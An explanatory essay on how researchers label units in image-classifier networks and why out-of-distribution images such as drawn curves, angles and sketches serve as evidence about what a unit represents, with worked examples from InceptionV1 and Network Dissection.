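# Out-of-distribution behaviour of neural network units as evidence for their semantic content

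## What is a unit said to represent, and when is an image outside the training distribution?

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "beagle" or "fire engine". Most modern ones are artificial neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the constants in this arithmetic little by little until the scores fit a large collection of labelled pictures. The best-known collection is ImageNet, whose standard training set has about 1.28 million pictures, the great majority of them photographs, in 1,000 classes.

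Nobody chooses what a network's intermediate steps compute, so some researchers study them after training. They pick one unit, a small part of the network, look at the pictures that give it a high value, and propose a label. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this for InceptionV1, a classifier that Google researchers published in 2014, and reported units that detect curves, wheels, floppy ears and dog heads. Such labels are contentious. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that sceptical researchers think networks respond mainly to texture, and they remark that people lack clear language for the difference between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and "an object detector". One way to test a label is to try the unit on pictures unlike the training photographs, such as sketches, bare geometrical shapes or computer-generated images.

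### From pixels to activations

A colour picture reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The network's basic part, the unit or neuron, takes a list of numbers x₁ … x_d, multiplies each by its own weight, and adds up the results together with a constant b:

a = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

This sum is the pre-activation. The unit then returns

y = max(0, a)

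which is its activation. The function max(0, a) goes by the name of rectified linear unit, or ReLU. (Usage varies: lecture notes from Duke University give the name "activation" to a itself.)

Suppose the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5 and b is −1. The inputs 1, 0, 3 give a pre-activation of 2.5 and an activation of 2.5, and people say the unit fires. The inputs 0, 2, 1 give a pre-activation of −2.5 and an activation of 0, so the unit is silent. Pre-activations of −0.01 and −50 both give an activation of 0, so a researcher who records only activations can't tell an input that almost made the unit fire from one that fell far short. UBC's *Lecture Notes, Week 12* describe the sum as the similarity between the input and the unit's weights.

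Connecting every unit to every pixel would take a wasteful number of weights, according to course notes from Stanford University. A convolutional network therefore gives a unit a small window, say 5 by 5 pixels (75 weights, counting the three colours), and slides the same weights across the whole picture. Each position yields one activation, and these activations form a grid called a channel. In a small example from a TU Delft handout (2022), twelve sets of weights turn a picture of 32 by 32 pixels into twelve channels of the same size. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, a pooling step shrinks each channel to 16 by 16, and a last layer turns the result into ten class scores. Real classifiers stack many such layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's channels as input, so a unit deep in the network responds to a larger patch of the picture than a unit near the start.

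In work on convolutional networks, "unit" usually means a whole channel, because all positions in a channel share the same weights. A channel produces a grid of activations for each image, so a researcher who wants a single response has to reduce the grid to one number, such as its maximum or average.

Units respond to different features at different depths. According to *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, first-layer units in vision models are mostly colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which respond to small striped patches at a particular angle. Olah and colleagues found units that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels several layers later, and units that respond to wheels and dog heads in still later layers.

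### Units and features

In the slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), Olah estimated that he and his co-workers understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 units "quite well". They were judging their own labels, and the estimate still excludes most of the units. Some of the rest don't fit a single label. One InceptionV1 unit, 4e:55 (layer 4e, unit 55), responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues could find no property shared by all three, and they call such units polysemantic.

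Perhaps, then, the single unit is the wrong thing to label. If a layer has 500 channels, its activations at one position are 500 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space. Each unit is one axis of that space, while a feature is any direction in it and so may combine many units. For example, unit A might return 1 for cat faces and car fronts, and unit B might return 1 for cat faces and dog legs, with both returning 0 otherwise. The label "cat face" fits neither unit. But A + B is 2 for cat faces and 1 for car fronts and dog legs, so max(0, A + B − 1) is nonzero only for cat faces.

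A layer may even hold more features than it has units. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the computations inside trained networks, set out this idea under its usual name, the superposition hypothesis. The features can share units with little interference as long as each is rarely active. To pull them apart, researchers train a second, small network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations h that a layer of the first network produces. In a common version it works like this:

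- An encoder computes f = max(0, W h + c), a list much longer than h. Each entry gives the strength of one candidate feature.
- A decoder rebuilds the layer's activations as a sum: f₁ times a first direction, plus f₂ times a second, and so on. The directions make up the SAE's dictionary.
- Training penalises two things, the distance between h and the rebuilt version, and the total of the entries of f. The second penalty drives most entries to zero for any given input.

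When an SAE works well, it turns thousands of mixed activations into a short list of active features, which a researcher can label as others label units. Sharkey and colleagues report, however, that the reconstruction loses information. When researchers replaced the real activations in GPT-4, a language model, with the output of a 16-million-entry SAE, its performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. They also point out that the features an SAE finds depend on its training data.

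The term "feature" is hard to define, partly because it is ambiguous. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls the notion "central yet elusive".

### The dog unit, its vehicle and its content

Olah and colleagues use "feature" both for a thing inside the network, as when they write that weights connect features, and for a thing in the picture, such as a dog's head. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish these using two terms from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, and the content is the object, property or situation it represents. On a map, the ink is the vehicle and the coastline is the content. In a classifier, the vehicle might be the activation of one unit or the strength of a direction across many. It is simplest to use "feature" for the direction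 and "property" for what is in the picture.

This splits one vague question into two. The first is where in the network the vehicle is, including whether it is one unit or a direction and which layer it is in. The second is what its content is. An earlier forum post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, illustrates the second question with a vision model that might represent dogs or only "fluffy looking things".

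Unit 4b:409 of InceptionV1 fires for ImageNet photographs of dogs' heads. Olah asked in his slides how anyone could know that it isn't a snout detector with a wide window, or a detector of some fur texture that occurs only on heads. He answered that an image optimised to excite the unit contains snout, eyes and fur in a head-like arrangement, which suggested to him "something more like a dog head". Whether that settles the question depends on how far such images can be trusted. A simplified, hypothetical version of 4b:409, here called the dog unit, fires for photographs of dogs and has two competing labels, *dog head* and *fur*. Both labels apply to the same vehicle, the unit's activation, but assign it different content.

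A unit that has content can misrepresent its input. If the dog unit represents dog heads, its activation on a fur hat is an error, but if it represents fur, the activation is correct. Williams and colleagues define a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about something external and so drive suitable behaviour. They note that philosophers have rival theories of what makes such a component represent cats rather than cat-shaped things.

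### Four questions about a response

Neuroscientists have been making claims of this sort about brain cells for much longer. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sorted the evidence behind such claims into four kinds, and they suggest that the scheme suits artificial networks too. Write s for the property in the proposed label, r for the response, and n for other properties of the picture. The entropy H of a quantity is one's uncertainty about it, in bits. The mutual information I of two quantities is the number of bits by which learning one reduces the uncertainty about the other. A vertical bar means "given". For the dog unit and the label *dog head*, the questions become:

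- Sensitivity, I(s;r) / H(s): how much does the activation reveal about whether a dog head is present?
- Specificity, I(s;r) / H(r): how much of the variation in the activation do dog heads explain?
- Invariance, 1 − I(n;r | s) / H(r | s): once it is settled whether there is a dog head, do breed, pose, lighting or background still make a difference?
- Functionality, which has no such formula: do later layers use the activation as information about dog heads?

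Pohl and colleagues warn that sensitivity and specificity don't have their medical meanings here. Suppose ten of 100 pictures contain a dog head, and we record only whether a unit fires. A unit that fires for all ten heads and for 30 of the other pictures has a sensitivity of 0.31 and a specificity of 0.15. A unit that fires for five of the heads and for no other pictures has a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.65. In the medical sense, the first unit is more sensitive because it never misses a head, but its firing is poor evidence of a head because 30 of the 40 pictures it fires for don't contain one.

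In a brain, noise and shifts of attention keep specificity below 1. A trained classifier in normal use returns the same activation every time it processes the same picture, so any variation the label doesn't explain must come from something else in the pictures. Low specificity is therefore more informative in a network than in a brain.

The scores also depend on which pictures and properties a researcher includes. In Pohl and colleagues' example, the ripe apples all happen to be red, so a response to colour looks like a response to ripeness.

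Testing functionality requires an intervention, because a unit can carry information that nothing downstream uses. Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment in which stimulating a monkey's motion-sensitive neurons shifted its reports of movement towards the direction those neurons respond to most strongly. The equivalent test in an artificial network is to edit the network. Olah reported that InceptionV1 misclassified animals facing right after he and his co-workers removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks. This is good evidence that the unit affects the class scores, but it doesn't show exactly what the unit contributes.

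Pohl and colleagues intend the scheme to describe how scientists study representations, and they leave the question of what a representation is to philosophers. So two people could agree on all four answers and still disagree about whether the dog unit's response to a fur hat is an error.

### Outside which distribution?

A network's training distribution is the population of pictures from which its training set came, and an out-of-distribution picture is one that this population would contain rarely or never. The definition is empty until someone names the training set. The phrase also covers several quite different departures from it. With ImageNet as the reference, they look like this:

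| What is unusual | A picture of this kind |
|---|---|
| A familiar class in a new style | A pencil sketch of a beagle |
| A new class | A photograph of a giraffe, which is not among the 1,000 classes |
| An artificial stimulus, drawn from scratch | One black arc on a plain grey ground |
| An image optimised against the network | A tangle of eyes, snouts and fur that no real dog could have |

The giraffe photograph has ordinary light and texture, and only its subject is new. The sketch keeps the subject but leaves out the fur. The experimenter controls everything about the arc, which has no class or scene. Olah and colleagues drew curves of varying orientation and curvature and recorded how the curve units responded. An optimised image differs from all of these because it depends on the weights of the network being tested. A program starts from something like random noise and repeatedly changes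 the pixels to raise the chosen unit's activation.

There is good evidence that whether a picture's style is out-of-distribution depends on the training set, although researchers often treat it as a property of the picture alone. Two widely used test sets, ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) and ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions), count as out-of-distribution because they show ImageNet's classes in styles that differ from its photographs. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) compared both with LAION-400M, a set of some 400 million captioned web pictures. They found near duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

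Duplicates matter less than how common similar kinds of pictures are in the training set. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, which they defined as pictures with flat or simplified textures. Using a strict setting that undercounts renditions, they found that these made up at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set (roughly 5,000 pictures) and at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, a deduplicated version of LAION-400M (roughly 16 million). Pictures like a cartoon dog in flat colours are therefore rare in the training data of an ImageNet network but common in that of a LAION network.

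The same group trained CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions, on 57 million LAION pictures with the renditions filtered out, and again on 57 million drawn at random. On cleaned test sets of renditions, the model trained without renditions got 17.8% right and the model trained on the random sample got 39.6%. Their scores on photographs were close (39.7% and 37.0%). Some ability evidently carries over from photographs to drawings, but less than half of what CLIP's usual scores suggest. These scores are for whole models and don't directly measure single units, and the experiment covers only new styles. Still, a report that a unit in a CLIP model responds to cartoon dogs should include an estimate of how many cartoon dogs were in the training set.

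An image can also be more or less distant from the training set. In the 2023 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues scored each test picture by its similarity to its nearest neighbour in the LAION data. CLIP classified 35% of the sketches correctly when the nearest neighbour was remote (a similarity of 0.38, where 1 means identical) and up to 69% when the training set held a duplicate. They measured similarity with a CLIP model's embeddings, so "near" means similar in the representations of a network trained on web images. A sparse autoencoder adds another training set to specify, because a picture can be typical of the classifier's training data and still unlike anything the autoencoder was trained on.

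## Why do ordinary photographs leave a unit's content open, and how can unusual images help?

Researchers usually label a unit by looking at the photographs that activate it most. In 2015 Bolei Zhou and co-workers made this practice quantitative. They took the 60 images that most activated a unit, asked people what the patches responsible for the activation showed, and counted the unit as an object detector if more than 75% of the images got the same answer.

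A unit's top images share many features, and the unit may respond to only one of these features. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes how a unit that responds to cardboard cartons can get the label "cat", because cats often sit in the cartons people photograph. A unit that responds to spiderwebs can likewise get the label "spider". The curve units of InceptionV1 have many clocks among their top images.

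### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling. They assembled a collection called Broden, some 60,000 images with annotations that mark which pixels show which concepts. There are 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to parts, objects and whole scenes. For a unit k, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run every image x through the network and record the unit's channel, a coarse grid of activations A_k(x).
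2. Pool the activations from all positions in all images and find the threshold T_k that only the top 0.5% exceed, so that P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the annotations by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new points with weighted averages of their neighbours.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged grid reaches T_k. The marked pixels form a mask M_k(x), the region where the unit responds strongly.
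5. Compare the mask with L_c(x), the pixels annotated with concept c, by computing their intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σₓ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The bars denote the number of pixels. The sums exclude images without annotations of the relevant kind, so an image not annotated for texture does not affect the score for "striped". The unit's label is the concept with the highest score, and the unit counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

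This threshold is low. If the mask and the annotated region are equally large, an overlap of about 8% of each is enough. But scores are bound to be low because the mask covers only about 0.5% of all pixels. For a concept that fills 5% of them, even a mask entirely inside the annotated region would score 0.1. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

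They also had people check the labels for a version of AlexNet, a convolutional classifier from 2012, that was trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. Raters saw 15 images per unit with the most active regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of those regions. Among the units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% of the labels written by people.

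Another experiment bears on whether single units are the right thing to label. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256-dimensional activation space of the last convolutional layer, so that each new axis mixed all the units. The number of distinct concepts that matched an axis fell by 80%, even though the rotation loses no information and a network adjusted for it would give the same class scores. The original units therefore match nameable concepts far better than arbitrary directions do.

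It is less clear that the labels are right. A concept that is missing from Broden can't become a label, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer version of the work, reports a unit that the algorithm labelled "crosswalk" and people labelled "horizontal lines", and another that the algorithm labelled "chequered" and people labelled "windows". The stripes of a crosswalk occupy the same pixels as the crosswalk, so comparing masks can't distinguish the two. A rater looking at the highlighted patches could reasonably accept both labels.

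### Hit rates and false alarms

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) looked further down the list of images. They ran ImageNet's photographs through a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded about 5,200 units in the last three layers before the class scores.

Unit fc6.1199 is a less reliable detector of monarch butterflies than its top images suggest. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show monarchs, a proportion (0.98) that Gale and colleagues call the unit's precision. But the collection's 1,241 monarch images are spread over the unit's whole range of activation, and 72 of them (5.8%) produce an activation of zero.

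Gale and colleagues give the unit's hit rate at this strict threshold as 59 out of 1,241, or about 5%. This low rate counts less against the unit than it seems to, because a list of 60 images can't hold more than 60 monarchs. A fairer measure is the share of a class that excites the unit more than any image from another class does. The highest value in the network was 8%, for a unit in the next layer that also favours monarchs, so at least one picture of something else excited that unit more than 92% of the monarchs did.

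A lower threshold lets through more monarchs but also more other images. To find the best compromise, Gale and colleagues used a score called informedness, the share of monarchs above the threshold minus the share of other images above it. Unit fc6.1199 reaches 0.82, but they report that over 99% of the images above this threshold are not monarchs. (Their other figures imply slightly under 99%.) A high score and a large share of false alarms can occur together because other images outnumber monarchs by 580 to 1. For example, a threshold that let through 90% of the monarchs and 8% of the other images would also score 0.82, but it would let through about 1,100 monarchs and 58,000 other images. The share of false alarms therefore mostly reflects how rare monarchs are in the collection, and the monarchs that don't activate the unit are better evidence against the label.

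Gale and colleagues also examined 49 units, in three networks, that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 from the three bus classes. The unit with the highest IoU for buses (0.11) in the InceptionV1 network trained on ImageNet fired for 99% of the bus photographs but also for 82% of the others, and none of the 100 images that activated it most strongly came from a bus class. The best of the 49 units had 58 bus photographs in its top 100. Some of these apparent errors may be correct detections, because ImageNet gives each photograph a single class. If a unit fires for a street scene labelled "traffic light", that counts as an error even if there is a bus in the scene.

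Gale and colleagues say that how selective a unit must be to count as an "object detector" is partly a question of terminology. One reasonable standard they mention is that, at some threshold, the unit should give more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. They interpret fc6.1199 as responding to some unknown property that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. If they are right, the unit has some content, but its label describes that content incorrectly.

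Better scoring can catch part of this problem. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 ways of scoring a label and illustrates the problem with a hypothetical unit that fires only for pets. Given pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the unit fires only for the dogs and the cat. A researcher who inspects only those three pictures would give "animal" the same perfect score as "pet". IoU also counts the animals for which the unit doesn't fire, so "pet" scores 1 and "animal" scores 0.5. In a test on real units, Oikarinen and colleagues made correct labels too broad by adding random images until each label covered twice as many. The score based on top images fell in 0% of cases, and IoU fell in 99.8%.

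Oikarinen and colleagues show that nearly all these scores depend on two lists, one with the unit's activation for each image (or pixel) and one recording whether the labelled property is present there. If two properties are present in exactly the same places, the second list is the same for both, so no scoring rule that uses only these lists can distinguish them.

### Why more photographs don't help

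Properties that go together in this way are confounded. For the dog unit, the two properties are a dog's head and the short fur of its face, which Olah worried 4b:409 might be responding to. Photographs of dogs from behind don't help, since they show neither. A useful picture would show a dog's head without the fur, or the fur without the head.

Let ε be the probability that a picture drawn from the training distribution has one of the two properties without the other. Among n pictures, the expected number that distinguish the labels is nε. If ε is zero, this number is zero for any n. If ε is one in 100,000, a million photographs will include about ten such pictures, perhaps of hairless breeds or dogs shaved for surgery. These pictures are already out-of-distribution in the sense of being very rare, and they also have other unusual features, such as bare skin and bandages.

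Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated the problem for a whole network. They trained a small network without convolutions to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind, but it could have been using at least three rules, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. When they moved the stars and moons to other corners, performance fell to chance, so the network had been using position. No number of further pictures with the stars and moons in their usual corners would have revealed this. Geirhos and colleagues add that very large natural datasets have the same defect, because features also occur together in the real world,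 as cows and grass do.

Searching the photographs can still help when the confounding is only partial. For each top image, Bouanani and colleagues find the most similar picture among those that activate the unit less than average. They then give both sets to a model that can describe images and prompt it to list what appears in the first set but not in the second. A photograph of a cat without a carton barely activates the unit, which is enough to correct the label "cat". But the method needs photographs that show one feature without the other, and hardly any exist for the head and the fur of a dog's face.

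The network's weights still determine what the unit does with a furless dog head, as they do for any grid of pixel values. The photographs don't include one, so someone has to draw it to see how the unit responds.

### What makes a picture a good test

How much a picture can tell us depends on how differently the competing labels predict the unit's response. The likelihood ratio expresses this as

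P(result | the unit tracks heads) / P(result | the unit tracks fur)

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the two labels after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

As an illustration, take two equally likely labels for the unit, *dog head* and *fur*. Under either label, the unit fires for an ordinary photograph of a dog's head with probability 0.95. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, so no number of such photographs changes the odds. Now suppose the unit is shown a line drawing of a dog's head with no fur, and fires with probability 0.8 if it tracks heads and 0.1 if it tracks fur. If it fires, that favours heads by 8 to 1 and raises the probability of *dog head* from 0.5 to 8/9, or about 0.89. If it didn't fire, that would favour fur by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5 to 1.

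The result of 0.89 holds only if these two labels are the only candidates. A third label, *two dark spots above a third one*, fits the eyes and nose of the drawing and also predicts firing with probability 0.8. If all three labels start out equally likely, *dog head* ends at 0.47. The drawing nearly rules out fur but doesn't distinguish between the other two labels, so the experimenter needs another picture, such as three dots with no outline around them.

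The starting odds also matter. Geirhos and colleagues recommend a version of Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology against crediting an animal with a higher ability when a simpler process explains its behaviour. They describe rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint. Someone who follows this rule might give *dog head* a probability of only 0.2 before the test, and 0.67 after the unit fires.

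### The same-mechanism assumption

So far the calculation assumes that the drawing affects the unit through the same internal computation as photographs do. This is the same-mechanism assumption, and it can fail. Thick black lines on white have much stronger edges than most things in a photograph, so the early layers might produce such large values that a later unit fires for almost any drawing. Or the large blank areas might produce so little activity in the early layers that the unit does not fire, even though it would have fired for a photograph of a furless head.

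Suppose there is a one-third chance that the drawing doesn't engage the usual mechanism, and that in this case the unit fires half the time whatever its content. Then

P(fires | heads) = 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.70

P(fires | fur) = 2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.23

The ratio falls from 8 to 3, and the probability of *dog head* after the test falls from 0.89 to 0.75. For the sceptic who started at 0.2, the probability is now 0.43, so *fur* is still more likely.

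The damage also depends on what the unit does when the usual mechanism isn't engaged. If it then fires only 5% of the time, the numbers look quite different:

| Assumption about the drawing | The unit fires | The unit is silent |
|---|---|---|
| It certainly engages the usual mechanism | 8 to 1 for heads | 4.5 to 1 for fur |
| One-third chance that it doesn't, and the unit then fires half the time | 3 to 1 for heads | 2.6 to 1 for fur |
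| One-third chance that it doesn't, and the unit then fires 5% of the time | 6.6 to 1 for heads | 2.0 to 1 for fur |

If unusual images usually fail to activate a unit, a response to one of them is strong evidence of the unit's content, while no response is weak evidence. An experimenter can check this by testing the unit on line drawings of teapots and chairs. If it responds to many of those, its response to a line drawing of a dog is little evidence that it represents dogs.

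Testing more drawings in the same style adds less evidence than independent tests would. The drawings probably share the risk of not engaging the mechanism, since the style as a whole either engages it or doesn't. If the unit fires for five drawings that share this risk, the combined ratio is only about 22. If the risks were independent, the five ratios of 3 would multiply to 3⁵ = 243. Five pictures that lack fur for different reasons, such as a drawing, a clay model and a photograph of a bald dog, would therefore be better evidence than five drawings.

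Researchers can also check the assumption by comparing the weighted terms that add up to the unit's pre-activation for a photograph with those for a drawing. If the same few terms supply most of the sum in both cases, this supports the assumption, at least for that layer. If the drawing reaches a similar total through different terms, its high activation isn't good evidence about what the unit does with photographs.

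Geirhos and colleagues discuss the similarly named "same strategy assumption", according to which a network that performs like a human must work like one. The same-mechanism assumption is instead about one unit's responses to two kinds of picture.

### Severe tests

A related idea in the philosophy of science needs no prior probabilities. Mayo (2026), in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, states it as a minimum requirement: data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of finding the claim's flaws. Photographs of furry dog heads do not meet this requirement because, in the example above, the label *dog head* would pass 95% of the time even if it were false. With the line drawing, a false label would pass 10% of the time, or 23% allowing for doubt about the mechanism.

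Mayo was responding to *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*, in which Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers often claim networks resemble human minds without having tested the claim severely. They say severe tests are especially important here because an opaque model with many free parameters may solve the same task in several ways. In one of the experiments they have in mind, as Mayo describes it, people and networks learned to sort objects into categories that depended on how the parts were arranged, such as which part was above the other. Both did well. When the experimenters kept the parts but swapped their positions, people changed their answers and the networks didn't, so the networks had evidently been relying on the parts rather than their arrangement.

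In a comment on Mayo's post, Bowers describes a more recent case and an objection to this kind of test. Centaur, a model of how people behave in psychology experiments, predicted withheld data better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. Bowers and his co-workers then changed the materials in a memory task and found that Centaur could often recall 256 digits, while people recall about seven. A journal editor rejected their critique, partly because nobody should expect the model to perform well in extreme situations. Bowers replied that it is hardly extreme to expect a model of human memory to have a limited memory.

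If the claim is only that the dog unit picks out dog heads among ImageNet photographs, the unit's failure to respond to a line drawing of a dog head doesn't refute it, because the claim doesn't cover drawings. But then the claim also gives no reason to prefer the label *dog head* over *fur*, since both labels pick out the same photographs. Anyone who prefers one label is committed to a prediction about pictures that fit only one of them, and it is fair to test that prediction.

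Geirhos and colleagues set three conditions for a good out-of-distribution test: the images must differ clearly from the training data, there must be a well-defined correct answer, and most current models must find the test hard. These conditions were written for whole networks. The third matters little for a single unit, because an easy test can be as informative as a hard one, but the second applies directly. White noise, for example, is far from any photograph, but whether a unit's label is *dog head* or *fur*, we would expect only that it stays silent. A response to noise would therefore count against both labels without favouring either. The most informative pictures change the property in question and as little else as possible. Cue-conflict images go further by combining two conflicting properties in one picture, such as a cat's shape and an elephant's skin.

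Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) point out in *Beyond accuracy* that neuroscientists discovered what many cells in the visual system respond to by showing animals plain bars, which look nothing like a natural scene. They also warn against reading too much into matching outputs, giving the example of two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which return the same sorted list for every input but reach it by different steps. Similarly, a unit that fires for both a photograph and a drawing meets a condition its label requires, but the steps that led to the two activations may still differ.

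## What do drawn shapes show about units that respond to curves and outlines?

Neuroscientists who show bars to an animal usually change one property of the bar in steps, such as its angle, and plot a cell's response at each step as a tuning curve. If a cell responds to vertical edges, its tuning curve over angle peaks at vertical. The method suits image classifiers well because an experimenter can draw any number of shapes and the responses contain no noise.

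In the most detailed study of this kind, from 2020, Nick Cammarata and his five *Zoom In* co-authors examined ten units in layer 3b of InceptionV1 that seemed to detect curves. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months. Hardly anyone disputes that networks contain edge detectors, but many researchers doubt that they contain detectors of ears or faces. Olah and colleagues place curve detectors on the border between these two groups. Curves are also easy to draw, and the units are close enough to the pixels for researchers to trace their connections all the way back.

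"This unit detects curves" can mean several things, so Cammarata and his co-authors separated four claims:

| Claim | What it says | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | The curve makes the unit fire, rather than something that accompanies curves | Images optimised to excite the unit; tracing its activation back through the weights |
| Generality | The unit fires for curves of many sizes, colours and textures | Drawn curves |
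| Purity | The unit has no second, unrelated function | Hand-labelled photographs at every level of activation |
| Family | The units together cover all orientations | Rotated photographs and drawn curves |

### One curve unit among the photographs

The manual work covered only one unit, 3b:379. Its average pre-activation on patches of ImageNet photographs is about −200, and it fires for only 11% of them. When it does fire, the activation is usually weak, because the frequency of activations falls exponentially with their size.

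The patches that excite the unit most contain clear curves at one orientation. Those that excite it weakly tend to contain curves that are too flat or slightly turned. Patches with a pre-activation near zero mostly contain straight lines or no arcs. The most negative values come from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation, so these curves lower the unit's pre-activation more than the absence of a curve does.

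Cammarata took a fixed number of patches from each band of 100 on the activation scale, more than 800 in all. Without seeing their activations, he sorted them by hand into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, curves at an opposing angle, and unrelated images. The groups separated cleanly by activation.

Many patches that activated the unit were outside the two curve groups. To find out why, the team multiplied the activation of each unit in the previous layer by its weight to 3b:379 and made a picture of the results. In many cases the picture showed a faint curve that Cammarata had overlooked. The team suggests that in these cases the unit detects curves better than a person does. But the unit's strongest weights lie along an arc, so the picture could show an arc even for a patch of dense texture, which makes it a weak check on whether the photograph contained a curve.

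Sampling equally from every band also hides how rare strong activations are. When the bands are weighted by their true frequencies, most of the patches labelled as curves are ones where the unit fires weakly or not at all. A small labelling error could produce this result. Suppose the unit fires strongly for one patch in 10,000, always for a curve, and the labeller mistakenly sees a curve in 1% of the other patches. There would then be about 100 apparent misses for each detected curve. For this reason the team did not report a hit rate.

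They instead asked which patches contribute most to the unit's average activation, multiplying each activation by its frequency. For example, if 10% of patches produce an activation of 10 and 1% produce 300, the rare strong activations contribute three times as much to the average. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the average activation of 3b:379. The team attributes the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy images that make the unit misfire. That may be right, but the labels don't rule out a weak second function, so of the four claims, purity has the least support from photographs.

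### Drawing the curves

Curves in photographs have no recorded measurements, and they appear alongside other things, such as the numbers on a clock face. The team therefore wrote a program that draws a single curve with a chosen orientation and radius. They showed the network curves covering a grid of orientations and radii, and plotted the activation of unit 3b:379 as a heat map.

The unit responded as expected from its label. The most effective drawings were close in orientation and curvature to the image optimised to excite the unit, and they raised its activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The region of high activation on the heat map was roughly triangular because the unit responds to a wider range of orientations when the curve is tighter. A tight curve turns through more angles (a full circle contains all of them), so more of its rotated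 versions include a piece at the angle the unit responds to.

Twenty-four standard deviations sounds far beyond anything in a photograph, but it may not be. Suppose that the unit's activation is zero for 89% of patches and that the other 11% follow an exponential distribution with mean m. The overall mean is then 0.11m and the standard deviation about 0.46m, so 24 standard deviations above the mean is about 11m. The share of patches that exceed this is

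0.11 × e⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.000002

or about two in a million. Layer 3b covers each photograph with several hundred positions, so ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs would contain more than a thousand patches that excite the unit this strongly. The estimate depends on the exponential shape continuing into the far tail. If it does, a drawn arc is out-of-distribution as a picture, but the activation it produces is within the range that photographs produce.

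The drawings also help show what causes a unit to fire, though the team relied mainly on optimised images and on tracing activations for this. A lone arc has no clock hands or wheel spokes, so if the unit fires for it, the unit doesn't need those features to fire.

Drawings in other colours, and filled shapes in place of outlines, supported the claim that the units respond to curves in general, but this invariance is approximate. Olah and colleagues report that the curve units respond more strongly when the two sides of the curve differ in colour, and slightly more strongly when short lines run perpendicular to it. The second effect, which they call combing, also occurs in networks trained to recognise scenes. Nobody knows its cause. Curves in the modern world often have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks on the rim of a clock, and the units might also help to detect fur.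 Combing might instead be a by-product of how earlier layers detect that a line stands out from its surroundings. The label *curve* is slightly too simple if the units fire more strongly because the lines suggest a rim or fur, but not if combing is only a by-product.

### Angles as a test against the curve label

Curve units respond partially to straight edges within a narrow range of orientations. This response is compatible with the label *curve*, since a straight edge can be thought of as a curve of infinite radius, but it also suggests the label *any contour at roughly this orientation*. Tests with drawn curves can't show which label is right, because a curve that fits one also fits the other.

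Cammarata and his co-authors tested the rival explanation with angles, which they varied much as they had varied the curves. On the heat map, the activations formed two separate lines, one for each arm of the angle, where that arm ran along the tangent of the preferred curve. The unit responded most where the two lines met, which is where the whole angle most resembles the preferred curve. The team then rounded off the corner in stages until the angle became an arc. The peak activation rose at every stage, and the gap between the two lines on the heat map gradually filled in.

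If the unit responded to any contour at the right orientation, rounding the corner should have made little difference. The result therefore favours interpreting the unit as a detector of *curves*, though its response is a matter of degree, since an angle only roughly resembles a curve and gets a weaker response. A cross, a spiral or a patch of stripes could still excite the unit for some other reason. The team acknowledges that nobody can draw all possible shapes and chose angles as a good test case.

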